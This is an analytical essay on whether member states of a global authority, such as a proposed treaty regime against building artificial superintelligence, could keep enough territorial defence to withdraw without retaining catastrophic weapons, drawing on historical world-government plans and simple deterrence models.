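# Could members of a global authority keep enough defence to leave it, without keeping the means of catastrophe?

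## What would the authority hold, what would members keep, and why does exit matter?

A global authority is a body with worldwide jurisdiction that can use force to impose at least some prohibitions on states. People have proposed one since antiquity, mostly under the name of world government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) lists war and weapons of mass destruction among their main reasons. The atomic bombings of 1945 made those reasons urgent. In *Atomic War or Peace*, Einstein (1947) called for a supranational regime to which states would hand over their armies, keeping only local police. Some writers on AI now reason similarly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian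 group that warns of human extinction through AI. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop every country from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

A global authority strong enough to stop any state from building catastrophic weapons may be strong enough to rule without limit, and once its reach is worldwide, no outside power remains to check it or take in people who flee. A treaty may give members a right to withdraw, but that right means little if the authority can force them back. One possible answer is to let members keep enough defence to deter the authority from forcing them back, but not the means of catastrophe.

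### The case for an authority

*The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*, sets out the nuclear case for a global authority. Deterrence worked between the United States and the Soviet Union, but it has to keep working for as long as rival states have nuclear arsenals. The two powers came close to nuclear war over Cuba, even though, according to the essay, neither's basic security depended on the issue. Next time, a faulty warning system or a panicking leader could be enough to start a war. The only apparent permanent remedy is an entity with the power to stop states and smaller groups from acquiring nuclear arsenals.

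The timescale is shorter for AI. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A joint American and Chinese pause without enforcement elsewhere would hold only until the next developer caught up, probably a couple of years later. So the halt has to cover every country, and if the usual sanctions don't stop a state, they allow for more forceful ways of disrupting it. They doubt that better defences could replace a halt, because some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, may stay much cheaper to use than to defend against.

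Ilya Somin, a law professor who favours free trade and open borders, argues in an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the world can solve its problems without a world government. A handful of powers produce most greenhouse gases and own most banks, so an agreement among them would achieve most of what is needed even if other countries did nothing, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 curbed the pollution that was destroying the ozone layer. Partial compliance brings roughly proportional relief from problems like these, but a treaty that covers nine-tenths of the states able to build a doomsday weapon may leave most of the danger in place. Somin's examples leave room for a few powers to agree among themselves and then press the rest, which is close to what Scher and colleagues have in mind. He distrusts that too, because the stronger and more central such institutions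 become, the likelier they are to turn into a world state in all but name, and fewer people may notice the danger if it isn't called a world state.

### The fear of a tyranny with no outside

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant thought that reason pointed towards a single state of all nations, but he settled for a league of free states because he saw that states would refuse anything more. He also thought separate states better than a merger under one dominant power. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that laws lose their force as a government extends its range, so that "a soulless despotism" finally collapses into anarchy. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* attributes to him another argument, which matters most for exit. In a world of several states, other states can remove a tyrant, and the tyrant's subjects can flee or rebel with help from abroad.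 Rebels against a world government would have nowhere to hide and no outside support.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several twentieth-century objections to world government. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr feared that a world government over peoples with little in common would need authoritarian methods to rule at all. Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, expected it to pursue its own organisational interests at the expense of states. The philosopher John Rawls thought it would become either a global despotism or a fragile empire, torn by civil strife as regions tried to win their freedom. That strife is largely over exit, so a rule against leaving would not prevent it.

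Somin supposes a democratic world government with a 1 per cent chance of falling to dictatorship in any given year. The chance that it falls at some point in a century is about 63 per cent. Somin gives 37 per cent, which is the chance that it stays democratic throughout (0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times). With a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, the risk over a century would be just under 10 per cent. Nobody knows the true rate, and a constant rate is a simplification. The argument depends only on the yearly risk not falling quickly towards zero, and on a dictatorship lasting once it is established.

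Somin argues that a global totalitarian regime would last because the pressures that ended such regimes in the past came from outside. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, and the example of freer and richer neighbours helped to undo the Soviet bloc in the late 1980s. A global regime would face neither, and better surveillance might also protect it from coups. Even so, he guesses that the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two of founding a world government is far below 50 per cent.

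The political scientist Daniel Deudney replies, according to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, that governments justify conscription, martial law and the suppression of dissent by pointing to foreign enemies, and that a world government would have none. That is a real difference from ordinary states, but it is less reassuring for an authority whose main task is to hunt for secret weapons laboratories and data centres, because a hidden enemy can also justify emergency powers. Koenig-Archibugi (2025), in the version of *A Democratic Global Polity is More Feasible and Desirable than Many Think* that Democracy Without Borders published, objects that the prediction of tyranny or global civil war rests on factual assumptions about politics and not on philosophy. He is right, but no world state has ever existed, so there is little direct evidence to test either his optimism or Somin's fear.

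Some advocates accept the danger and argue that the alternative is worse. In a 1945 *Atlantic Monthly* article that, according to Time, Raymond Swing had ghost-written, Einstein said he feared the tyranny of a world government but feared another war more. Scher and colleagues argue similarly. Their agreement would centralise AI infrastructure, monitor AI training and track researchers, and they concede that governments could misuse all of this. But they argue that, on the present course, a private company will probably build superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. They suggest multilateral controls, narrowly drawn powers and transparency as safeguards. Multilateral control may well restrain Washington and Beijing while they distrust each other. It would protect other countries less, because the agreement's governing council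 would begin with only those two members, and it would not protect them at all if the two made a deal at their expense.

Both camps argue from precaution. Scher and colleagues hold that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable, and Somin holds that even a small chance of permanent totalitarianism should make people hesitate. Precaution alone is not enough to decide between them, which is a reason to look for an arrangement that lowers the risk of totalitarianism without raising the risk of extinction.

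### What exit would change

Exit means a member state's withdrawal from the authority, lawful or not. Suppression is the authority's use of force, blockade or cut-off to stop or reverse an exit. Exit capacity is the forces, infrastructure and technology that make an exit hard to suppress. Einstein wanted members to have no exit capacity and would have forbidden secession, though he admitted that civil war was a risk.

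A rough model shows why it matters whether a tyranny can end. Let *p* be the yearly chance that a free order turns tyrannical and *r* the yearly chance that a tyranny gives way to a free order. In the long run, the world spends a share *p*/(*p* + *r*) of its time under tyranny. If nothing can end the tyranny, *r* is zero and the share tends to one, however small *p* is. With *p* at 1 per cent and *r* at 2 per cent, the share is a third. These figures are only illustrative, but in this model a modest chance of recovery can matter as much as a large cut in the chance of falling into tyranny. The ability of members to leave would raise *r*, and it might also lower *p* if would-be tyrants expected to lose territory and revenue by overreaching.

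Even in the best case, exit can do only so much. A member armed only for its own defence could shelter refugees and show the rest of the world a different way of living, but it could not invade and overthrow the authority, as the Allies did Nazi Germany. Exit is also a power of governments, while Somin's central worry is about individuals who want to "vote with their feet". A dictator who takes a member out of the authority behind strong defences may be locking his own people in. The possibility of exit also weakens Deudney's reassurance, because an authority that may have to fight its own members again has potential enemies, and so a reason to tax and conscript.

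### A possible division of powers

Catastrophic capability means nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, together with AI systems able to cause harm on a comparable or greater scale. An authority can keep such a capability from its members through a monopoly, where it alone holds the capability, or a ban, where nobody does. Einstein ultimately wanted a monopoly in which a United Nations with its own forces would hold atomic bombs, but only to deter an aggressor or rebellious nations from atomic attack. Scher and colleagues want a ban on superintelligence for as long as the danger lasts, potentially decades. One possible condition they give for lifting it is a single, globally monitored development project, which would be closer to a monopoly.

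A member's ability to leave depends heavily on whether the authority holds nuclear weapons or they are banned entirely. An authority with the world's only nuclear arsenal can threaten a departing member with it, and an army organised for home defence cannot counter that threat. A ban removes the threat but leaves the authority without a nuclear deterrent if a member secretly builds a bomb.

Neither arrangement requires members to disarm completely. The political scientist Alexander Wendt, who thinks a world state inevitable, holds that it would have to be able to enforce a collective response to threats but would not have to abolish national armies, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. A division that leaves members with exit capacity might look like this:

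| Field | The authority holds | Members keep | In dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | The only arsenal (monopoly) or none (ban); powers of inspection | Power stations, medical uses | Plants that make reactor fuel and could also make material for bombs |
| Biology and chemistry | Powers to inspect and to close sites | Medicine, vaccines, farming, chemical industry | Research on dangerous pathogens |
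| AI | Dangerous AI (monopoly) or the power to prevent it (ban) | Civilian AI | Large data centres, AI research, military use of permitted systems |
| Conventional forces | Enough to stop a member from building forbidden weapons | Territorial defence | Long-range missiles, aircraft and drones; the size of the authority's own forces |
| Infrastructure | Access for inspectors | Energy, food, communications and payments that work without outside help | Advanced chips, satellites and other goods with few suppliers |

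Dangerous AI here means any AI development or systems that an agreement forbids or reserves to the authority, and civilian AI means any that members may still build and run. The line between them varies between agreements. Territorial defence means forces organised to resist on home ground, with little ability to fight far beyond it.

The division depends on four conditions. Members' defences must be strong enough to deter suppression. Those defences must not let members conquer their neighbours. Forbidden capabilities must be separable from ordinary industry and from civilian AI. And it must be possible to tell an exit from a breakout, in which a member rushes from permitted activity to a forbidden capability before others can stop it.

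The authority must be able to stop a member from building a bomb, but must also expect defeat or unacceptable losses if it tries to stop a member from leaving. These requirements seem incompatible because the same troops and aircraft could be used for both tasks. Meeting both is conceivable because the tasks differ in size. Halting a weapons programme may only require destroying a few known sites, while reversing an exit may require occupying a country and governing people who do not want the authority there. The gap narrows if the authority can force a member to stay by bombing power stations or cutting off trade, since neither requires holding ground.

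The limit on conquest could draw on Kant, who wanted states to abolish standing armies in time because their constant readiness menaces other states, but thought it "entirely different" for citizens to train periodically to defend their country. But whatever its owner intends, a force large enough to deter a world authority could look overwhelming to a small country next door. If the force could also attack, the neighbours would have good reason to ask the authority to disarm it.

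An authority that bans too little technology leaves members within reach of catastrophic weapons, while one that bans too much can strip them of the industry and computing they would need to survive on their own, even if it enforces the ban honestly. Scher and colleagues hope to leave existing AI models and specialised uses such as self-driving cars alone. But they also expect that the restrictions on research might have to widen if new ways of building AI appear, so members have to worry about who would make that decision.

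An exit may be hardest to tell from a breakout in the first weeks. A departing member will probably send the inspectors home, because they work for the body it is leaving, and a member about to build a forbidden weapon would do the same. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement, which allows AI chips to continue to exist, might let a country that broke it move fast, leaving others little time to intervene. An authority with so little time would have to act before it knew what the member intended. If it believed that missing a single breakout could be fatal, it would have a reason to treat every exit as a breakout.

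## How have earlier plans for a world authority divided armed force?

Most people who planned a world authority after 1945 did not need to distinguish an exit from a breakout, because they intended to leave members too weak for either. Some later writers let members keep their armies, and one let them keep nuclear weapons as well. The plans range from full disarmament of members to full retention of their forces, and the closer a plan is to full disarmament, the less a member could do if the authority refused to let it leave.

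### Members with little more than police

In August 1947, more than 400 people from over 20 countries met at Montreux, Switzerland, to campaign for a world federation, according to Democracy Without Borders' *The Montreux Declaration for federal world government revisited* (2022). Their *Montreux Declaration* (World Federalist Movement, 1947) called for national forces no larger than internal policing required, and for federal armed forces strong enough to protect the federation and its members. The federation would also own and control atomic development and any other discovery capable of mass destruction. The American Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch plans had proposed something similar for atomic energy a year earlier.

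The delegates did not mention withdrawal, but they wanted "suppression of all attempts against the security of the federation". In *New Thinking on an Old Dream*, the economist Yunker (2015) suggests that they may have had departing members in mind. Nazi Germany and other fascist states had left the League of Nations in the 1930s, and in 1947 people remembered that as an early sign of aggression.

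A committee under Robert Hutchins, chancellor of the University of Chicago, with Giuseppe Borgese as its secretary, turned similar ideas into a constitution. *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution* (Hutchins, Borgese and colleagues, 1948) had governments "surrender their arms" to a republic that would be "indivisible and one", though members would keep domestic militias. A Chamber of Guardians, made up of the world president and six elected members of the world legislature, would command the republic's forces and decide how large and how technically advanced the militias could be. The draft itself set no level, so the Guardians could have allowed militias fit for territorial defence but could also have cut them back as soon as a member looked likely to use them.

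The draft contains no procedure for leaving, and two of its articles would have made an attempt harder. If a majority of the Guardians believed that sedition was imminent in a region, any Guardian from that region would lose office unless the others unanimously decided otherwise. A region could therefore lose its say over the troops before it had done anything. In an emergency that threatened the republic's unity, two-thirds majorities in the legislature and the highest court could suspend freedom of speech, assembly and travel for six months at a time, with no limit on renewals.

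To guard against tyranny, Hutchins and colleagues barred serving officers from the Chamber, created an elected Tribune of the People to defend minorities, and gave members a court where they could bring cases against the world government. But these protections are all part of the authority itself, and would do little to protect a member once the people running it stopped respecting them. In a 1953 passage that Yunker quotes, Borgese wrote that the republic would have the forces needed "to repress insurrection and separation".

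In *World Peace through World Law*, which went through three editions between 1958 and 1966, the public servant Grenville Clark and the international lawyer Louis Sohn rewrote the United Nations Charter to create a world police force and disarm every nation completely. In a passage that Yunker quotes, they give two reasons why members could not keep even small armies. They thought that merely reducing the means of mass destruction would not remove fear and tension. They also thought that if nations kept even ten per cent of the armaments of 1960, it would be "impracticable" to maintain a police force strong enough to deal with any possible aggression or revolt.

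Even members that keep only ten per cent of their arms can require a large police force, because the strength the police need depends on what they may have to fight. Suppose that members together kept a tenth of the armaments of 1960, that rebels gained control of a third of these, and that the police needed three times the rebels' strength to be confident of winning. The police would then have to be as strong as all the members put together. These ratios are only illustrative, but they show how quickly arming the members increases the size of the police force needed. The argument rules out armed members only if the authority must be able to win every possible fight, including one to stop a member from leaving.

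Sohn also wanted the police to have nuclear weapons. The Harvard Crimson's *U.N. Police Force With Atom Power Favored by Sohn* (1955) reports his argument that inspectors can control future production but "you can't inspect the past", so the force would need enough bombs to offset any that the big powers had hidden. Those bombs would also threaten a departing member that had hidden nothing.

Clark and Sohn expected the force to fight rarely. According to World Federalist Movement – Canada's *The Clark-Sohn Plan*, world courts would try individuals who broke world law, including heads of government. Enforcement might therefore begin with an arrest warrant for a prime minister. To keep the force from seizing power, Clark and Sohn would have limited each state to 3 per cent of its personnel, barred nationals of the twelve most populous states from its top command, and kept its bases out of those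 states. Sohn suggested islands such as Malta, Iceland and Ceylon for the main bases.

*Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* (1965), which grew out of a study for the American arms control agency, treats these safeguards as fantasy. It points out that the rules would take military weight from the most capable countries and give it to the least capable, and that Clark and Sohn offered no evidence that this could work. The economist Thomas Schelling had suggested stationing such a force inside the large industrial countries instead. Even if the safeguards worked, they would mainly protect against a coup by one country or a few generals. They would not help a member that had left against a force lawfully ordered to bring it back.

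### The superpowers' version

On 20 September 1961, the Soviet and American ambassadors to the United Nations presented the *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations* (Zorin and Stevenson, 1961). Its principles for "general and complete" disarmament are usually called the McCloy-Zorin principles, after the chief negotiators. Under them, states would keep only the non-nuclear forces agreed to be necessary for internal order and the safety of citizens. They would disband their armies, end military training and supply troops to a United Nations peace force.

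The Montreux delegates and Sohn had favoured a monopoly on weapons of mass destruction, but the two governments chose to ban them and eliminate every stockpile and means of delivery. The governments also required disarmament to be balanced at every stage, so that no state or group of states could gain a military advantage. That would protect states from one another during the transition, but the principles contain no similar protection against the peace force and no provision for withdrawal.

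Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, thought his government could accept the text because it was "not a disarmament agreement or plan", according to a note in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*. The American plan, the State Department's *Freedom From War* (1961), followed five days later. In its third and last stage, reproduced in the blog post *un disarment stage 2* (2013), disarmament would continue until "no state would have the military power to challenge" the peace force. A United Nations report lists Soviet and American draft treaties from the spring of 1962 among the papers before a disarmament committee, but no treaty followed.

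The American draft came close to allowing territorial defence in one respect. *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* summarises the draft as shrinking national forces until they could not project any threat beyond their borders. A country with fortifications, mines and short-range missiles might meet that condition and still be very hard to invade. But the draft also required a peace force that no state could challenge, and an army that could hold its border against that force would count as a challenge.

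Some readers of the 1965 study suggested that states might keep control of factories and other facilities useful in war, provided they used them only as agents of the world body. The study rejects this, because a state that controls such facilities could cripple the world body's force by withholding them. If that is right, an authority that no member can challenge needs control over much of its members' industry as well as their weapons, since even a country without an army could use independent infrastructure to resist.

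### Members with their own armies

Yunker argues that a right to withdraw from a world federation would be "essentially meaningless" to nations that had no armed forces to back up the decision. In the typical postwar plan, the federation would treat withdrawal as treason and meet it with force, and members would have given up the weapons to resist. He thinks fear of such concentrated power is the main reason most people reject world government.

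Yunker's alternative is a Federal Union of Democratic Nations whose members would have a permanent right to withdraw peacefully whenever they chose and to keep whatever forces they thought necessary, including nuclear weapons. The Union would have its own standing force with a nuclear capability, perhaps the size of France's or Britain's. National and Union troops would wear the same uniform and formally belong to one Union Security Force, but in an irreconcilable conflict a member could use its own troops to resume its independence. Yunker accepts that this does not fit the usual definition of a state, and proposes that a state need only be determined to hold its territory by all means short of civil war.

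He most fears an economic tyranny, in which a majority of representatives from poor countries taxes rich countries heavily to pay for a global welfare state. To prevent it, he would require every law to pass two votes, one weighted by population and one by the revenue each district contributes. Many people would see heavy taxation of the rich by an elected majority as ordinary democracy, so armed exit can protect privilege as well as liberty. Because each member would pay for its own forces, the richest would find it easiest to leave.

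Yunker sees general disarmament as a goal that is probably many decades away. Until then, a member could build up a nuclear arsenal without breaking any rule of the Union.

### Positions in between

The political theorist Luis Cabrera would divide armed force among regions larger than a state. In a passage that Yunker quotes, he imagines each region having forces that could respond to violence within the region or elsewhere, and perhaps a global force to support them in a crisis or help oppose an aggressive region. Under such a scheme, a region might be strong enough to leave, but a single state would first have to overcome its own region's forces.

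Daniel Deudney would do without a central army that rules over states. In a passage Yunker quotes, he criticises earlier writers for wanting an "omnistate" that would hold all nuclear capability over disarmed or dismantled states. He would keep territorial states and add a system of mutual restraints on nuclear weapons, building on the arms control of the nuclear era. A member would have little to leave except these restraints, and leaving them would be hard to distinguish from preparing to build a bomb.

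Wendt (2015), in *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, would let states keep their armies but not the right to decide alone when to use them. He compares these armies to the national guards of the American states, and considers a United Nations army helpful but not essential. Without its own army, the authority would have to send some members' troops against others. Governments that might one day want to leave could refuse to take part, which would make it harder for the authority to suppress a member. But they could also refuse to act against a member that was building a forbidden weapon.

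| Plan | What members keep | What the centre holds | A member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreux, 1947 | Forces for internal policing | Armed forces; atomic development and similar discoveries | No stated rule, but the federation suppresses threats to its security |
| Draft world constitution, 1948 | Militias within limits that the centre sets | All other forces and arms production | Has no lawful way out |
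| Clark and Sohn, 1958–66 | No armies | A world police force, with atomic weapons in Sohn's 1955 version | Could not resist the police force |
| McCloy-Zorin principles, 1961 | Non-nuclear forces for internal order | A peace force of members' troops; nobody has weapons of mass destruction | No stated rule |
| American plan, 1961–62 | Forces unable to threaten anyone abroad | A peace force that no state can challenge | Could not resist the peace force |
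| Wendt | Armies, without the right to use them alone | The final decision on any use of force | Commits a crime |
| Cabrera | Forces organised by region | Perhaps a force for crises | Would meet its region's forces first |
| Deudney | States and armies under nuclear restraints | No world state; restraints bind all sides | Others may rebuild nuclear weapons |
| Yunker | Any forces they choose, nuclear weapons included | A nuclear-armed force of middling size | Goes freely |

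### Four answers to secession

A world state founded to prevent nuclear war might start wars of secession instead. Cabrera raised this worry about institutions built quickly and mainly for security. In *Can a World State Remove the Threat of Nuclear Annihilation*, the political scientist Pavković (2015) examines four responses. An authority can override a member's claim to independence on moral grounds, deter the member from leaving, treat leaving as a crime, or allow it.

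The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued on moral grounds for a Global Safety Authority that could kill people if necessary to destroy the nuclear weapons of states that refused to give them up. He held that the right to live "trumps" national sovereignty. For practical reasons, he exempted Russia, the United States and possibly some other powers. He did not discuss leaving the authority, but Pavković reasons that ranking life above sovereignty would also justify force against a weak state that tried to leave. Pavković objects that such a war could turn nuclear even if it were morally justified. He also doubts that preventing a merely possible catastrophe can justify actions that are certain to kill people now.

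The first objection matters most when the departing state or one of its allies has nuclear weapons. If no member had any, suppression would be less likely to end in a nuclear exchange. But Etzioni's justification would also be much weaker, because a country that leaves with only conventional forces endangers far fewer lives than one that leaves with nuclear weapons.

The writer Jonathan Schell relied on deterrence. States would abolish nuclear weapons but keep the ability to rebuild them, so a violator would soon face rearmed rivals. Pavković replies that this threat may fail against a state that is losing a conventional war and expects occupation. Such a state might rebuild its weapons and use them anyway, and neither Schell's scheme nor Deudney's removes the danger that drives it to do so. Pavković does not use this as an argument for territorial defence, but it is a good one, because a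 member that can stop an invasion with conventional forces has less need of nuclear weapons.

Wendt would treat secession as a crime. In Pavković's account of Wendt's 2003 article, people in a world state would come to share an identity while keeping their national ones. Anyone who tried to secede would be trying to recover the right to make war. Wendt conceded that enforcement alone would bring only "temporary security". Pavković adds that nationalism normally includes a demand for self-determination, which this state could not grant. A shared identity might not keep the peace either. Pavković imagines groups disagreeing so deeply about, say, keeping people alive on machines that the state can't collect revenue and sends in the police. If the group under attack fought back, the state's use of force would have started a secession, which its law was meant to prevent.

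Yunker would let member states leave the Union, but Pavković points to a problem when the people of a member state disagree about leaving. Yunker would keep the Union out of internal wars for its first 30 or 40 years, but after that it might intervene to save lives. If secessionists resisted the intervention, the Union could end up suppressing an exit it had promised to allow. Any authority that recognises a right to leave will face this problem, because a government that decides to leave rarely has the support of everyone in its country.

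Pavković's larger objection is that Yunker makes exit safe by giving up the rapid removal of nuclear danger. Yunker's Union can let members go because it never took charge of their security. Nuclear-armed states would still provide most of it, and humanity would remain exposed to annihilation while the Union slowly built trust. Yunker accepts this risk because he thinks an all-powerful world state is too dangerous and too unpopular to create. The risk would be greater with AI if the danger arrives as quickly as Scher and colleagues expect. If members could build any AI they liked, as they may build any weapon under Yunker's plan, trust that took decades to build might come too late.

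### The missing middle

Pavković's argument leaves an authority two choices. It can try to contain secession by threats or punishment, which may fail, or it can renounce force against secession, which leaves the nuclear danger largely in place. This assumes that a member that leaves the authority also escapes its ban on weapons. But an authority could let a former member stop paying its taxes and obeying its courts, and still enforce the ban by destroying a bomb factory on that member's territory.

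Each of the earlier plans has only part of what the proposed division needs. The American draft of 1962 would have confined national forces to their own territory, but would also have made them useless against the peace force. Wendt lets members keep armies, but they could not lawfully use them to leave. Yunker gives members the right to leave and the forces to defend that right, but also lets them keep nuclear weapons. Removing those weapons from his plan would be a substantial change, because somebody would have to inspect members for hidden weapons and keep inspecting those that had left. The inspectors would need the backing of a force strong enough to stop a weapons programme in a country with a working army.

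Clark and Sohn thought that even a tenth of the armaments of 1960 would be too much for members to keep. They did not want members to be able to leave, so they had no reason to ask what minimum force leaving would require. Yunker did want members to be able to leave, but he let each one choose its own forces and never worked out the minimum it would need to resist being forced back.

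## What makes an exit too costly to suppress?

The more the authority wants to keep a member, the stronger that member's defences need to be. A small member that no others would follow might need only a modest army, but a rich one whose departure would prompt others to leave might need more force than its neighbours could tolerate.

### Denial and punishment

A member can deter suppression by denial, which means persuading the authority that an attack would probably fail, perhaps because its troops could not take or hold the capital. It can also deter by punishment, persuading the authority that even a successful attack would bring unacceptable losses. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, illustrates the difference with crime. People could protect themselves from criminals with masonry walls and electric wires, but they mostly rely on hurting criminals afterwards, or threatening to.

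A member with only territorial defence is better at denial than at punishment. It can make an occupation long and bloody, and it can withhold goods that other members need. But it cannot strike the authority's headquarters on another continent, so most of the harm it does falls on the invading soldiers. James Madison also relied on denial when he argued in 1788 that the American state militias would far outnumber any army the federal government could raise.

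A simple model combines the two kinds of deterrence. Let *V* be the value to the authority of keeping the member, *p* the authority's chance of success if it uses force, and *C* the expected cost of trying. (The earlier model of tyranny used *p* for something else.) The authority suppresses the exit when *p* × *V* exceeds *C*. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

| Situation | *V* | *p* | *C* | *p* × *V* | What the authority does |
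|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No territorial defence | 100 | 0.9 | 30 | 90 | Suppresses |
| Defence that only lowers the chance of success | 100 | 0.5 | 30 | 50 | Suppresses |
| Defence that only raises the cost | 100 | 0.9 | 60 | 90 | Suppresses |
| Defence that does both | 100 | 0.5 | 60 | 50 | Lets the member go |
| The same defence, but other members would follow | 160 | 0.5 | 60 | 80 | Suppresses |

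In this example, neither denial nor punishment is enough alone. To rely only on denial, the member would have to cut the authority's chance of success below 30 per cent. To rely only on punishment, it would have to raise the authority's cost above 90. With both, the member is safe as long as *V* is below 120. If *V* rose to 160, the member would need to cut the chance of success below 37.5 per cent or raise the cost above 80. No fixed level of defence guarantees a safe exit, because a member controls its own army but has much less control over *V*. For example, a suspicion that the member was building a forbidden weapon could suddenly raise *V* far higher.

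*C* includes only the losses that matter to the people giving the orders. Elected leaders have to answer to soldiers' families, but a dictator may not. If a dictator cares about only half of the 60, the effective cost falls to 30 and he attacks a member that a democratic authority would have let go. He probably also has a higher *V*, since a free neighbour sets an example that Somin thinks can undermine a dictatorship. Defences that would restrain a decent authority may therefore fail against a tyrannical one, which members most need protection from. Denial is more reliable here, since even a ruler indifferent to casualties gains little from a failed invasion. AI that could replace soldiers and police would lower *C* further, because fewer people would have to risk their lives or agree to take part.

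The authority can also choose how to force a member back, so the member is safe only if no method is worth trying. Suppose the authority would lose 20 by bombing power stations and have a 40 per cent chance of bringing the member back. It would then bomb (an expected gain of 40 against a loss of 20) even though it would not invade (50 against 60). A member whose army can stop an invasion may therefore also need air defences and large stores of food and fuel.

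Deterrence depends on the authority's own estimate of *p*, which may be wrong. A member with excellent but hidden defences could have to fight a war that displaying them would have prevented.

### Why governments fight for land they hardly need

*Who Counts?* (Griffiths, 2017) describes how states weigh what they would gain and lose by letting a region go. The region may have resources, military value or a place in the national myth. Yet states often fight long, costly wars to keep land of little value, which would make no sense if *V* included only the land's value.

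The political scientist Barbara Walter explains many of these wars as attempts to deter other groups that might secede. In *Building Reputation*, Walter (2006) used data on all separatist movements between 1956 and 2002 and found that governments were significantly less likely to accommodate a challenge if the country had many ethnic groups and if the land that might later be disputed had a high combined value. *Reputation and Civil War* adds laboratory experiments on undergraduates and studies of Indonesia and the Philippines. Walter argues that Indonesia fought in East Timor and Aceh more to show its other minorities that secession would bring heavy losses than to keep those two territories.

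Bormann and Savun note that several later studies cast doubt on Walter's argument, and in response they specify the conditions under which it should hold. So fear of setting a precedent probably drives some governments but not others.

The governments in Walter's data faced ethnic groups inside a single state, usually with no agreed way out. A global authority looks like an extreme case of the same problem, because every member could leave and the land at stake is most of the world, but its founding treaty could include a right to withdraw. Other members would then learn less about the authority's resolve from seeing it allow a withdrawal than from seeing it give in to a rebellion. The authority could also attach conditions, such as a notice period and a share of common debts, so that one member's departure did not imply that anyone could leave on any terms. The right and its conditions help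 only while the authority respects the treaty.

Precedent can also favour restraint. *Separatist Wars, Partition, and World Order* (2021) describes an implicit bargain among the major powers since the 1950s. Each expects that if it tries to change borders by force, others may do the same to its detriment. The resulting norm works in some respects like an arms control agreement. A similar fear might restrain a global authority. Members that see it invade a neighbour may decide they could be next, and refuse to supply troops or leave while they still can.

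The last row of the table assumes that a failed attempt to stop the first member leaving would encourage others to leave no more than letting it go would. Defeat could easily be worse, because it would show everyone that the authority's forces can lose. Suppose the authority loses another 40 from further exits if it fails. Its expected gain then falls from 80 to 60 (half of 160, minus half of 40), which only just covers the cost. Several members could also leave on the same day, which would divide the authority's forces and lower its chance of success against each of them, without any member needing an army able to fight abroad.

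### Leaving early and striking early

The balance of power between a member and the authority will change over time, and each has reason to act before it shifts against them. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell made this a standard explanation for war, known as a commitment problem. Two governments may both prefer a peaceful deal, but the one that expects to grow stronger cannot bind itself to honour the deal once it is stronger.

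The member whose defences hold *p* at 0.5 and *C* at 60 can leave safely now. If the authority is modernising its forces and the figures will be 0.8 and 40 in five years, the member won't be able to leave safely then, because the authority would stand to gain 80 at a cost of 40 by suppressing the exit. Even a member with no complaint must therefore decide now whether to trust the authority indefinitely, since by staying it gives up the chance to leave safely later. The constitution that Hutchins and colleagues drafted in 1948 would have put every region in this position, because the Guardians could cut the militias whenever they liked.

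The authority has the opposite worry about a member that is growing stronger. Suppose the member is weak today, with *p* at 0.9 and *C* at 30, but is building defences that will soon make suppression pointless. If the authority disarms it now, it can expect a gain of 60 (nine-tenths of 100, minus 30). If it waits, it keeps the full 100 only if the member chooses to stay. Striking first is therefore the better choice if the authority thinks the member is more than 40 per cent likely to leave later. The Yugoslav federal army took weapons from the territorial defence forces of Slovenia and Croatia in 1990, a year before both republics declared independence.

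Keeping adequate forces from the authority's founding would therefore be safer for members than disarming and rearming later, which would look like preparation to leave. A treaty could set both a minimum and a maximum for members' defences, but these limits would not keep the balance steady for long if new technology favoured one side.

Butt (2017), in *Why Do States Fight Some Secessionists but Not Others?*, applies the commitment problem to secession. A new state shifts the international balance of power quickly and substantially. Butt argues that this effect on external security, more than a country's ethnic make-up or political institutions, determines whether a government answers separatists with force or concessions. A worldwide authority would have no foreign rival for a departing member to join, so the first exit might alarm it less than secession alarms an ordinary state. A second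 exit might alarm it more than the first, because the two former members could ally.

### Threatening to leave in order to get something else

Members that can leave safely can also use the threat of leaving to extract concessions. Southern politicians in the United States did so for decades before the Civil War to protect slavery.

In the model, the most the authority would concede to keep a member is the member's value minus the authority's expected gain from suppression. Without territorial defence, suppression has a net expected gain of 60, so the authority would concede at most 40. With territorial defence, suppression is not worth trying, so the authority would concede up to 100. The member would usually get less than these limits, because leaving would hurt it too. To win concessions, it only has to make the authority believe it might leave, even if it doesn't want to.

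If a member demands money in return for staying, the other members lose some revenue by agreeing. The danger is greater if it demands lighter inspection of its laboratories or data centres. Other members with similar forces would ask for the same, and by granting these demands the authority could prevent every exit but end up with a ban that nobody had to obey. If the authority also enforced the ban on former members, threatening to leave would give a member less leverage over the inspectors, but no member could ever leave completely.

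Members would also have unequal power to extort. Rich members could demand a great deal, because they can afford strong defences and the authority values their taxes and industry most. A poor member that the authority would hardly miss could demand very little, even if the authority treated it badly.

### Conventional defence against a nuclear monopoly

An authority with the world's only nuclear weapons could threaten to destroy a city unless a member that had left came back. This would be compellence, a threat meant to make someone do something, whereas deterrence is a threat meant to stop someone from doing something. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, note that theorists expect compellence to be harder than deterrence and that empirical studies support this. A threat that would have kept a member from leaving may therefore fail to bring it back.

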